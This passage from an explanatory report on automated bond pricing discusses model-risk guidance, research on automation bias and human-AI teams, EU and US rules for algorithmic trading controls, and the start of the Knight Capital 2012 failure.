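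To reconstruct the first step, the firm needs the inputs as they stood at the time, the age of each input, and the version of the model. If it runs a retrained model on corrected data six months later, it may end up explaining a price that was never quoted. A supervisor will also want to know why the system sent the bid at all. If it did so because the order was below the dealer's $3 million limit, the firm can explain that a larger order would have gone to a trader. This is what Yeo and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation, one that states what would have changed the outcome.

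If no one approves each trade, nobody needs a list of contributions while the request is open. The trust score is still useful, but software uses it. A dealer could send every order with a score above 15 cents to a trader, including the client's order, which would score 20 cents. That trader needs a fuller explanation than one who prices every bond by hand, because she hasn't been following this bond and must first find out why the system stopped.

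The validator's job becomes more important when traders no longer approve bids. If 10 in every 1,000 bids are badly wrong and traders catch half of them, removing the approval step doubles the number of bad bids that reach clients from 5 to 10, even though the model is as accurate as before. The firm also loses the record of where traders disagreed with the model, which they created by changing its suggested prices. A supervisor can no longer ask a trader what she was thinking and has to rely on what the system saved at the time.

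### Model-risk rules in the US and UK

For fifteen years, the main US guidance on these questions was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the revised guidance mentioned above. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank only for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

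The guidance applies to complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It covers CP+ but not a duration calculation in a spreadsheet. Before using such a model, a bank would normally state what it is for and have people with enough expertise and independence challenge it. Once the model was in use, the bank would compare its estimates with actual trades and keep checking whether it still works as markets change. There is no general requirement to explain each price.

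When a bank extends a model to a new use, sound practice includes considering further analysis and reviewing the existing controls. A dealer that switches a pricing model from advising traders to quoting automatically has put it to a new use, even if the code stays the same. Banks should also monitor models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code or data secret. For example, a bank can compare CP+ prices with its own trades.

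The UK's counterpart, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), remains in place. It covers banks, building societies and certain large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Other firms the PRA supervises must still manage their model risks. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a set of minor amendments from April, gives a firm 12 months to meet the expectations in *SS1/23* after it first receives this permission. Meeting them is not a condition of getting the permission.

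The expectations in the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* are more detailed than the American ones. A firm should keep an inventory of its models and rate each one for importance and complexity. A model that is hard to explain may get a higher complexity rating, which brings closer validation. For a pricing model, the firm's targets may include accuracy. The documentation should let an outside expert understand how the model works and replicate its results. For a vendor's model, it should at least let the firm validate its own use of the model.

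In its 2025 slides, the PRA reported that some firms listed AI models as low complexity in their inventories, even though their own policies rated such models at least medium. It also warned that checks every six months may be too infrequent for a model that recalibrates itself. A pricing model that retrains weekly would change about 26 times between checks.

The two countries also treat trading rules and AI agents differently. The US guidance excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, probably including a simple limit on order size. In the UK, a firm should consider applying the relevant expectations to complex rules that materially affect its decisions, as the rules for automatic quoting may. The US guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving each bank to choose suitable controls. The three US regulators plan to ask for information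 on how banks use such systems, according to a bulletin from one of them, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs and outputs, so an agent that reads a trader's sentence and fills in a ticket could well count as a model at a bank in London, even though the US guidance excludes it.

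## Whether human review improves the decision

A trader who reviews prices will change some good ones as well as bad ones, and her time costs money. Dealers who keep a trader in the decision usually assume that her review will improve the results, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how often she corrects bad prices and how often she changes good ones. Researchers have measured both missed errors and mistaken changes in other kinds of work.

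### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

The gain from having a trader approve every bid is:

gain = (bad bids caught × cost of each) − (good bids changed × cost of each change) − cost of time

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 bids, of which 20 are badly wrong and would each lose $45,000, like the bid after the unnoticed downgrade. The trader reviewing them changes 49 of the 980 good bids, or 5 percent, and each change costs the dealer $5,000. That cost is higher than the $3,000 the dealer normally earns on such an order because a client who gets poor bids may send fewer requests later.

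| Bad bids caught | Losses avoided | Cost of needless changes | Gain before time costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | $180,000 | $245,000 | −$65,000 |
| 6 of 20 | $270,000 | $245,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 of 20 | $450,000 | $245,000 | $205,000 |

The trader has to catch at least six of the 20 for her review to be worthwhile. Her wages hardly affect the result, since two minutes on each bid at $150 an hour cost only $5,000 in total. Delay can cost more. In *Reinforcement Learning for Corporate Bond Trading* (2024), requests queue on the trader's screen and expire within a few minutes. If ten trades that the dealer would have won expire while she is checking other bonds, the dealer loses another $30,000.

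Review can also cost more than it saves as the model improves. If only five bids in 1,000 were bad, they would lose the dealer $225,000 altogether. A trader who caught all five would save that amount, but if she still changed 5 percent of the good bids, those changes would cost the dealer about $249,000.

### Trusting the model too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and discount evidence against it, reduces the number of bad bids that a trader catches. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than the person, and it leads to needless changes.

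Algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct advice, may be more common than automation bias, or switching to a wrong recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation that contradicted it, and could switch. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 percent among the public and 3.9 percent among the cadets. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience may have protected them from automation bias, but did not appear to make them more willing to follow good advice.

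The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates automation bias with a randomised experiment on 2,784 people, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bias in the Loop*. The participants checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen labelled each figure as coming from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the figures so that they could control which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

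In the study by Beck and colleagues, some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group corrected fewer figures and missed more errors, which is the result the Safety Report cites. But this group also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

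In the example, one missed bad bid costs a dealer as much as nine needless changes. A desk that makes overrides take more work could lose money by missing more bad bids, even if its traders make the right choice just as often as before.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who were sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures.

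Participants caught 82 percent of figures with mistyped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21 percent of participants accepted it.

On a trading desk, a bid of 89.25 instead of 98.25 is like the mistyped digits, while a bid of 98.25 that ignores a downgrade looks normal. If traders caught errors at the same rates as in the experiment, review in the example would gain $493,000 if all the bad bids were obvious and $34,000 if none were. A trader might do worse, because more than half of the figures that counted in the experiment were wrong, and someone who finds an error in only one bid out of 50 has less reason to keep looking.

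Traders do have an advantage over these participants, who were online workers without expertise. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts doing work like their own, and the studies that found bias among such experts had much weaker evidence of it. This is encouraging for bond desks, but the studies are few and differ in other ways too. Expertise also doesn't help a trader account for a downgrade she hasn't heard about.

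### An experiment with a price that people could override

People may be more willing to use a pricing tool if they can overrule it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this in a laboratory with 300 participants. Each participant ran a firm that competed with one other firm to sell the same product, which cost nothing to make. In every round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers, who would pay at most 4, bought from the cheaper firm or split evenly if the prices were equal. After each round, the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing. Participants played five games, each against a randomly drawn rival.

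If both firms charge 4, each sells to 30 customers and earns 120. A firm that cuts its price to 3 sells to all 60 and earns 180, while its rival earns nothing. The algorithm had learned a strategy that makes such cuts unprofitable. It starts at 4, and if the other firm undercuts it, it charges 1 until both firms have charged 1 in the same round, then returns to 4. A firm that undercuts the algorithm earns at most 180 + 30 = 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 if it stays at 4. Participants who could use the algorithm knew that it was meant to maximise their long-run profit. They also saw how it had performed in an earlier experiment and practised against it.

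Normann and colleagues assigned 100 people to each of three treatments. In the first, participants set all their own prices. In the second, they could hand their pricing to the algorithm at the start of a game but could not take it back until the game ended. In the third, they could choose to receive the algorithm's recommendations and override them in any round.

| Treatment | Share who chose the algorithm | Average market price, all games | Average market price, last game |
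|---|---|---|---|
| Own prices only | Not available | 2.77 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 53% | 2.95 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations with override | 82% | 2.21 | 2.22 |

The market price is the lower of the two firms' prices. More people chose the algorithm when they could override it, but its use declined over time in both treatments. Prices were lowest with recommendations, even though anyone who ignored them would have been in the same position as people without an algorithm.

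The overrides explain much of this. When the algorithm recommended 4, participants followed it only 50 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the game, and otherwise mostly chose a lower price. When it recommended 1, they chose a higher price 32 to 43 percent of the time. This prolonged the price war, because the algorithm returned to 4 only after both firms had charged 1. When both firms had chosen recommendations, each earned an average profit of 68.66 per round, 43 percent less than the 120 each earned when both had delegated fully.

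Full delegation raised the average price to 3.16 in the first game, compared with 2.52 for people without the algorithm, but the effect later reversed. Many participants who kept control of their own prices repeatedly undercut rivals who had delegated. Those rivals earned about 21 per round, compared with about 90 for firms that delegated and did not face this tactic. Both sides would have earned more at a steady price of 4, so Normann and colleagues conclude that the participants who undercut their rivals cared about beating the other person. The rivals they beat had less reason to delegate again.

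The finding most likely to apply to dealers is that traders will adopt a tool more readily if they can override it, but will then reject some of its good suggestions. Normann and colleagues cite a similar result from earlier forecasting research, in which people who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts used it more, but their frequent changes made the forecasts less accurate.

The effect on profit is less likely to carry over. Overrides reduced profit in the laboratory because they disrupted a pattern in which two firms kept prices high at their customers' expense. On an RFQ, a trader who adds 5 cents to a suggested bid just to beat a rival pays the client $1,000 more. The dealer may count that as a bad override even though the client benefits.

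The participants also had no private information. The best reason to let a trader override the model is that she may know something it has missed, such as a downgrade. The experiment could therefore measure the harm from overrides but not their main benefit.

### Comparing the combination with the better of the two

ING found that traders with Katana did better than traders without it. A dealer that could let the model quote alone needs another comparison, between the trader with the model and whichever of them performs better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that allowed it, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They combined 370 results using a measure called Hedges' g:

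g = (average result of the combination − average result of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. Dividing by it lets us combine results measured in different units. The full formula also includes a small correction for sample size.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the standard deviation of pricing results were 10 cents per $100, a g of −0.23 would mean a price 2.3 cents worse per $100, or $460 on the client's order. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a trader does when she approves a bid.

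The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the studies Vaccaro and colleagues included used the same design for different tasks. People were right 55 percent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. People were right 81 percent of the time when identifying birds, the AI again 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

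This fits ING's experience in 2017, when its traders were still more accurate than Katana's algorithm. If a dealer's model is now more accurate than its traders on small orders in frequently traded bonds, having the traders approve the model's bids may make those bids worse. The traders may still be better judges of a company in trouble.

Newer research has mostly confirmed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. The experiments also varied greatly, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen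 at any one trading desk.

The new analysis strengthens the case for dividing the work between people and AI. Combinations of the two did better, by both comparisons, when they handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few for a clear result. Dealers already divide the work when they let software quote on small orders and send large ones to traders.

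Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that earlier experiments had given people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so its effect remains uncertain.

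How people interact with the AI may matter too. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. They estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B raised it by 16, even though Llama scored only 39 percent alone, compared with 55.5 percent for people alone. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself.

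Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. A suggested bid beside an approval button is this kind of one-way advice. An agent the trader can question is closer to the conversations, although nobody knows whether the benefit extends from exam questions to bond prices.

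### Evidence from financial markets

On 23 March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor because of Covid, and trading continued electronically. Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to estimate what the people on the floor had contributed. They compared the change in New York stocks with the change in similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no floor:

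effect of closure = (New York after − New York before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

Subtracting the Nasdaq change removes the pandemic effects that both groups of stocks shared. The gap between bid and ask grew for New York stocks, and their pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 percent, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). The floor then reopened in stages, with about a quarter of the floor brokers returning on 26 May and some of the market makers on 17 June, according to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* by SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association. Ringgenberg and colleagues used these stages to study why the floor mattered and concluded that meeting in person helps people pass on information that algorithms lack.

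Hu and Murphy (2020), however, studied the same closure in *Vestigial Tails?* and found that the quality of the auction that sets each day's closing price improved when the floor closed. Floor brokers had previously had almost exclusive access to that auction in the last ten minutes. The published version of the paper attributes the earlier problem to large last-minute orders that moved prices, which then tended to reverse. Roesch, by contrast, told his university that auction quality had deteriorated without the floor. The two teams may have measured different aspects of the auctions, but their findings make it hard to conclude that people improve every part of a market.

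Floor brokers handle clients' orders and don't approve an algorithm's prices. The closure is therefore some evidence that people have useful information, but it doesn't show whether a final check by a person is a good way to use it.

Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang built an AI model that used public data to predict stock returns over the next 12 months. It beat stock analysts in 54.5 percent of forecasts between 2001 and 2018, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). The analysts did better where institutional knowledge was crucial, such as with companies in financial distress, according to *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). When the researchers added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs, the combined model avoided about 90 percent of the analysts' extreme errors and 40 percent of those that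 the AI made alone.

The analysts in this study made their own forecasts without reviewing the AI's, and the model learned how much weight to give the analysts' forecasts. A dealer could use its traders' knowledge in a similar way by asking for their price before showing them the model's. If a trader who has heard about the downgrade enters 96.00 and the model estimates 98.40, the software can hold the bid because the two prices differ so widely.

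Human judgment is also affected by things unrelated to the bond. A researcher writing for Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, matched trading records with local weather. Human traders' tendency to sell winning investments and hold on to losing ones was stronger on cold mornings, while the weather had no measurable effect on algorithms.

The best-known human intervention in automated bond trading came in March 2020. According to the consultancy Greenwich, several of the largest banks shut down their automatic quoting because the algorithms could not keep up with the volatility. BloombergQuint's *Humans Top Bots in Covid Crisis Electronic Bond Trading Test* reported that telephone trades rose to a record, based on Tradeweb's figures. The banks clearly valued being able to stop the algorithms, but nobody knows what the algorithms would have earned or lost if they had kept quoting. Stopping a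 whole system is also a different decision from correcting one bid.

No published study appears to measure how often bond traders override a suggested price, or whether their overrides improve it. The nearest evidence comes from other industries. For example, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two large field experiments in online retail. Dealers could find out by recording the model's suggested bid, the bid the trader sent, and the price at which the bond next traded.

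They would need to keep such records for months, because people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They split the total effect of assistance into an immediate effect, when a person first uses the algorithm, and a habituation effect that develops with repeated use. A dealer can split the gain from review in the same way. If habituation means that a trader who catches ten of the 20 bad bids in her first month catches only four of 20 in a month a year later, a one-month trial would show a gain of $205,000 and miss the later loss of $65,000.

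Wang and Baiocchi also propose measuring how well people decide when they lose the algorithm after using it for a long time. Banks that plan to turn off automatic quoting in a crisis need to know this about their traders, who will then have to price bonds by hand in an unusually difficult market.

### When review is likely to work

A reviewer needs information that the model doesn't have. A third-party price such as CP+ doesn't help her check the model if the model started from the same price, as *Reinforcement Learning for Corporate Bond Trading* proposes for less liquid bonds. She could check it better with rating news, a call to another trader, or an estimate she made before seeing the model's.

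She also needs time to use that information. A trader who reviews 1,000 bids in a ten-hour day has 36 seconds for each. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables and still missed most of the errors that they needed to understand the rules to spot.

It is therefore better to send the trader fewer bids. Suppose software flags 100 of the 1,000 bids for review, including 12 of the 20 bad ones. If she catches half of the 12 and changes 5 percent of the good bids she sees, the dealer gains $248,000 before counting the cost of her time. Reviewing everything gains $205,000, so flagging is better even though eight bad bids go out unreviewed. Traders are also less likely to dismiss flags out of habit when there are fewer of them. Too many warnings can be useless, as in the Citigroup case of 2022, when a trader overrode a long list of them.

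*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI system that withheld some of its predictions from clinicians. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians failed to detect more problems. A trading desk that hides the model's price when confidence is low should check whether its traders miss more bad trades as a result.

Feedback lets traders learn which of their overrides were right. If a trader cuts the bid from 98.25 to 95.90 and TRACE later shows that the client sold at 95.95, she was right to distrust the model. If the client sold at 98.20, she turned away a good trade. The desk should show her both results, since a trader who hears only about the losses she failed to prevent will learn to change too many bids. If the client doesn't sell, the desk may have to wait for another trade in the bond or compare the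 bid with later quotes.

Finally, the trader must be free to refuse a trade. A desk that pays her for a high hit ratio penalises her each time she declines to bid, even if the bid would have lost $45,000. The desk can leave justified refusals out of the ratio and let her suspend quotes for a company without asking the person whose bonus depends on trading volume.

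## What the law counts as algorithmic trading, and the controls it then requires

A dealer can choose how many of its bids a trader reviews, but EU and UK law require particular tests, limits and monitoring wherever trading counts as algorithmic. Under the EU securities regulator's reading, algorithmic trading can include bids that a trader approves as well as automatic quotes.

### The definition and its exclusions

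Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in securities, defines trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether and when to place an order, its price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' summary, *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a system falls outside the definition if it only routes orders to trading venues, confirms orders, handles finished trades, or processes orders without determining any of their parameters.

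A bid that waits for a trader's approval is less likely to be exempt than the words about human intervention suggest. Under Article 18 of a separate EU regulation, human intervention is limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions by preset rules at any one of several stages, including generating a quote. The UK kept this article after leaving the EU, and Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces the British version.

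In February, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). In ESMA's view, a firm that makes a trader authorise each order still trades algorithmically if a computer determines the order's price, size or timing. Trading falls outside ESMA's reading of the definition only if a person determines every parameter. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

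Article 18 supports this reading, since one automated decision at one stage is enough to count as algorithmic trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, lists the required controls and also supports this reading. It exempts some algorithms from testing if people execute the resulting orders by hand. That exemption would be unnecessary if a person's involvement already put an algorithm outside the rules.

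However, MiFID II makes limited human intervention a separate condition, and ESMA's reading gives that condition little effect. A trader who spends ten minutes checking a bid before approving it has arguably gone beyond limited intervention. ESMA's briefing is not binding, so a court could still give the condition more weight.

### One bid, three answers

The test gives different answers for the client's bond depending on what the dealer's software does with its estimate.

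| What the software does | Is it algorithmic trading in the EU? | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Displays 98.40, and the trader types a bid | No, if execution isn't algorithmic either | Settled in ESMA's guidance |
| Fills in a bid of 98.25 and waits for approval | Probably yes | Inference from ESMA's statement on authorised orders |
| Sends the bid of 98.25 itself | Yes | Settled by the definition and Article 18 |

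ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017) answers a question about software that draws traders' attention to opportunities. Such software only informs the trader, as a displayed price does, and the trader still determines every parameter of the bid.

The client chooses the size of a pre-filled quote, but the computer sets the price, and one computer-set parameter is enough to meet the definition of algorithmic trading. If the trader changes the pre-filled price from 98.25 to 98.10, she has determined the price herself, and that bid may fall outside the definition. A dealer can hardly switch its controls on and off from one request to the next, so it makes sense to treat the whole system as algorithmic. In the UK, where ESMA's reading has no official standing, it is less certain whether a pre-filled quote counts as algorithmic trading.

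The legal distinction between the first two settings can depend on who enters the number, even though a trader who copies a suggested 98.25 into an empty box may give it no more thought than one who clicks to approve it. The setting in which a bid goes out unless the trader vetoes it is easier to classify. It belongs with the automatic quote because the computer starts the order.

The same reasoning applies to investors' tools and AI agents. An agent that sends an alert about a bond's spread only informs its user. If it fills in the amount and price limit on a ticket, it resembles the pre-filled quote, and if it accepts a dealer's bid, it trades algorithmically. According to ESMA, a tool that chooses between an aggressive and a passive way of executing an order also determines parameters, but one that only picks the venue does not. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016) adds that a firm doesn't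 trade algorithmically just by passing a client's order to another firm that does.

A pre-filled bid is therefore probably algorithmic trading under EU law, even though it would ordinarily be called decision support. ESMA also expects firms that trade without algorithms to have ways of stopping mistaken orders, such as price and size limits and warnings about old data feeds, but these firms have more freedom to decide how those controls work.

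### Where the EU AI Act stands

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits some uses, imposes strict duties on high-risk ones, requires transparency about others, and leaves the rest alone. A model that infers a bond's price from past trades probably meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

ESMA reported in a February 2026 briefing that AI-based algorithmic trading was not among the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act. The Act's article on human oversight applies only to high-risk systems, so it did not cover a dealer's pricing model, whether the model advised a trader or quoted by itself. The list is reviewed annually, so this could change. Transparency duties may already apply when an AI system is meant to interact directly with people, such as an agent that takes instructions in conversation.

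For now, the EU's oversight requirements for trading software come mainly from MiFID II and RTS 6. Neither mentions AI, but ESMA identifies two parts of RTS 6 that apply to it. A firm should consider its use of AI in its annual self-assessment, and its compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. From the second duty, ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This standard is much looser than requiring an explanation of each price. A validator's account of what usually affects the model's output might satisfy it, even if nobody could explain why one bid was 98.25 rather than 98.30.

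### Testing before release

A person designated by senior management must authorise a dealer's software before it may send its first bid. The dealer must also test the software away from its live trading systems, to check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, that it still works when markets are under stress, and that it exchanges messages correctly with each trading platform. On release, the dealer limits the number of bonds the software may trade, the number of platforms it may use, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it may build up.

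The exemption from testing covers only algorithms that choose investments and leave people to execute the orders by non-automated means. A dealer who uses pre-filled bids probably can't rely on the exemption, because the trader's click sends the bid electronically. This is another inference, since neither RTS 6 nor the briefing discusses the case.

Each material change requires new tests, and the firm must record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it. ESMA's examples of material changes include retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data feed, and using an algorithm for a new class of assets. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a dealer retrained its model every week and each version bid 1 cent higher than the last for a certain group of bonds, no single week's change would attract attention. After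 a year, though, the bids would be 52 cents higher, or $10,400 on the client's order. The dealer can catch this drift by comparing each new version with the last fully tested version as well as with the previous week's.

### Limits on every order

Once the software is in use, RTS 6 requires automatic checks on each order before it reaches the trading venue. These pre-trade controls include:

- a price collar, which blocks orders outside a set price range;
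- maximum values and volumes, which block unusually large orders;
- a message limit, which stops the firm from flooding a venue with new, changed or cancelled orders;
- an execution throttle, which switches off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on.

Parts of the regulation fit an exchange better than an RFQ. For instance, the size limits are meant to keep oversized orders out of an order book, which an RFQ doesn't have. ESMA says that binding quotes to both buy and sell need the same controls, because others can trade on them as soon as they reach the market. A dealer's answer to the client is only a quote to buy, but the client can trade on it just as quickly, so the controls very likely apply to it too.

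Each control catches a different mistake. If the dealer sets its price collar at one point on either side of the 98.40 estimate, the collar will block a mistyped bid of 89.25. But it will let through the bid of 98.25 after the unnoticed downgrade, as the 25-cent limit did in the earlier example, because both rely on the same outdated estimate. Firms choose their own settings, so a dealer can comply with the rule and still have this weakness.

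The throttle would limit the dealer's losses. If clients kept selling the downgraded bonds to the dealer in lots of $500,000, and the dealer lost $11,250 on each lot, a throttle set at ten purchases would stop its software after a total loss of $112,500.

When software splits an order, ESMA expects firms to check the original order, each piece, and the running total against size limits. Suppose an investor's algorithm is selling the $2 million of bonds in pieces of $500,000 and fails to register its own sales, so it keeps selling. A $600,000 limit on each piece would never stop it, but a check on the running total would stop it after the fourth sale.

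### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A hard block stops an order that breaches a limit, and the trader can't override it, while a soft block only warns the trader, who may proceed. ESMA regards hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. A limit that the head of the trading desk can waive is not a hard block. A trader also may not get round a hard block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

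RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional cases. The risk management function must verify the trade and a designated person must authorise it, and the exception applies only to that trade. Trading, risk management and compliance staff should all take part in setting the limits, so that the people who profit from a loose limit don't set it alone.

Soft blocks should have lower thresholds than hard ones. A desk might set a warning at $3 million and a hard block at $10 million. ESMA recommends making the trader take an active step to dismiss a warning, such as re-entering the order's details. This takes a few seconds and gives the trader another chance to notice an extra zero.

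This safeguard depends on someone being there to read the warning. If software quotes automatically, a soft block has to hold the bid until a person approves it, and the RFQ may expire in the meantime. A dealer that finds this delay unacceptable can lower its hard limits instead, but would then lose some good trades.

### Live monitoring and the kill switch

The trader in charge of the algorithm and staff from risk management or a separate control function must both monitor algorithmic trading in real time. Those staff must not report to the trader and must have the authority to challenge the trader. ESMA says that the head of the trading desk is not independent enough for this role, and that an IT department lacks the authority.

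Monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. That is too late to stop a purchase when the client accepts the bid at once, but it can prevent the next one. The choice of trigger matters more than the time limit. After the downgrade, the bid of 98.25 will set off an alert if the system compares it with the second-best quote of 95.90, but not if it compares it with the dealer's own estimate.

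The firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the switch.

A kill switch withdraws outstanding orders but can't undo a trade. If a dealer's software has sent 30 bids that are too high and clients have accepted five, the switch withdraws the other 25, but the dealer still owns five lots of bonds it overpaid for. RTS 6 therefore also requires plans for managing the remaining positions and for shutting a system down without disrupting the market.

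### The annual self-assessment

Once a year, the firm's risk management function must examine the algorithms, how the firm governs them, its emergency plans and its compliance with the law. It writes a validation report, which internal audit reviews and senior management approves. ESMA wants firms to state whether they comply with each article of RTS 6.

The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. The test shows whether the system can handle the load, but not whether its prices are accurate. A system could answer every request on time and still bid 98.25 for a bond worth 96.00.

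### The US market access rule

The main US rule applies to orders regardless of who or what produced them, so the US has no direct equivalent of ESMA's question about human intervention. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. One aim was to end "naked" access, in which brokers let customers send orders to a market under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it has sent orders worth $720 million.

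The rule requires a broker or dealer to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistaken. With limited exceptions, the firm must control these checks directly and exclusively. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Unlike RTS 6, the rule has no detailed list of tests, but it requires procedures for managing the risks of the firm's technology.

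The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives staff views, confirms that the rule covers quotes as well as orders, and manual entries as well as automated ones. Manual checks are enough only if no electronic system is involved before the trade is complete. A bid that a trader types into an electronic platform needs automated checks, even if she worked out the price on paper. In the EU, the same bid would fall outside the definition of algorithmic trading.

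The rule covers debt securities only when firms trade them on an exchange or an alternative trading system (ATS), a regulated type of US trading platform that is not an exchange. It doesn't apply when a client sells a bond to a dealer by telephone. It covers an RFQ only if the platform is an exchange or an ATS, so the client's $2 million order could be covered on one platform but not on another. The rule applies to brokers and dealers, not to the asset manager. When an asset manager trades directly on an ATS, the broker-dealer that runs the platform must provide the checks.

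### Knight Capital, 2012

The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to old software. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It still contained the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more of the smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

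In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers to prepare for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

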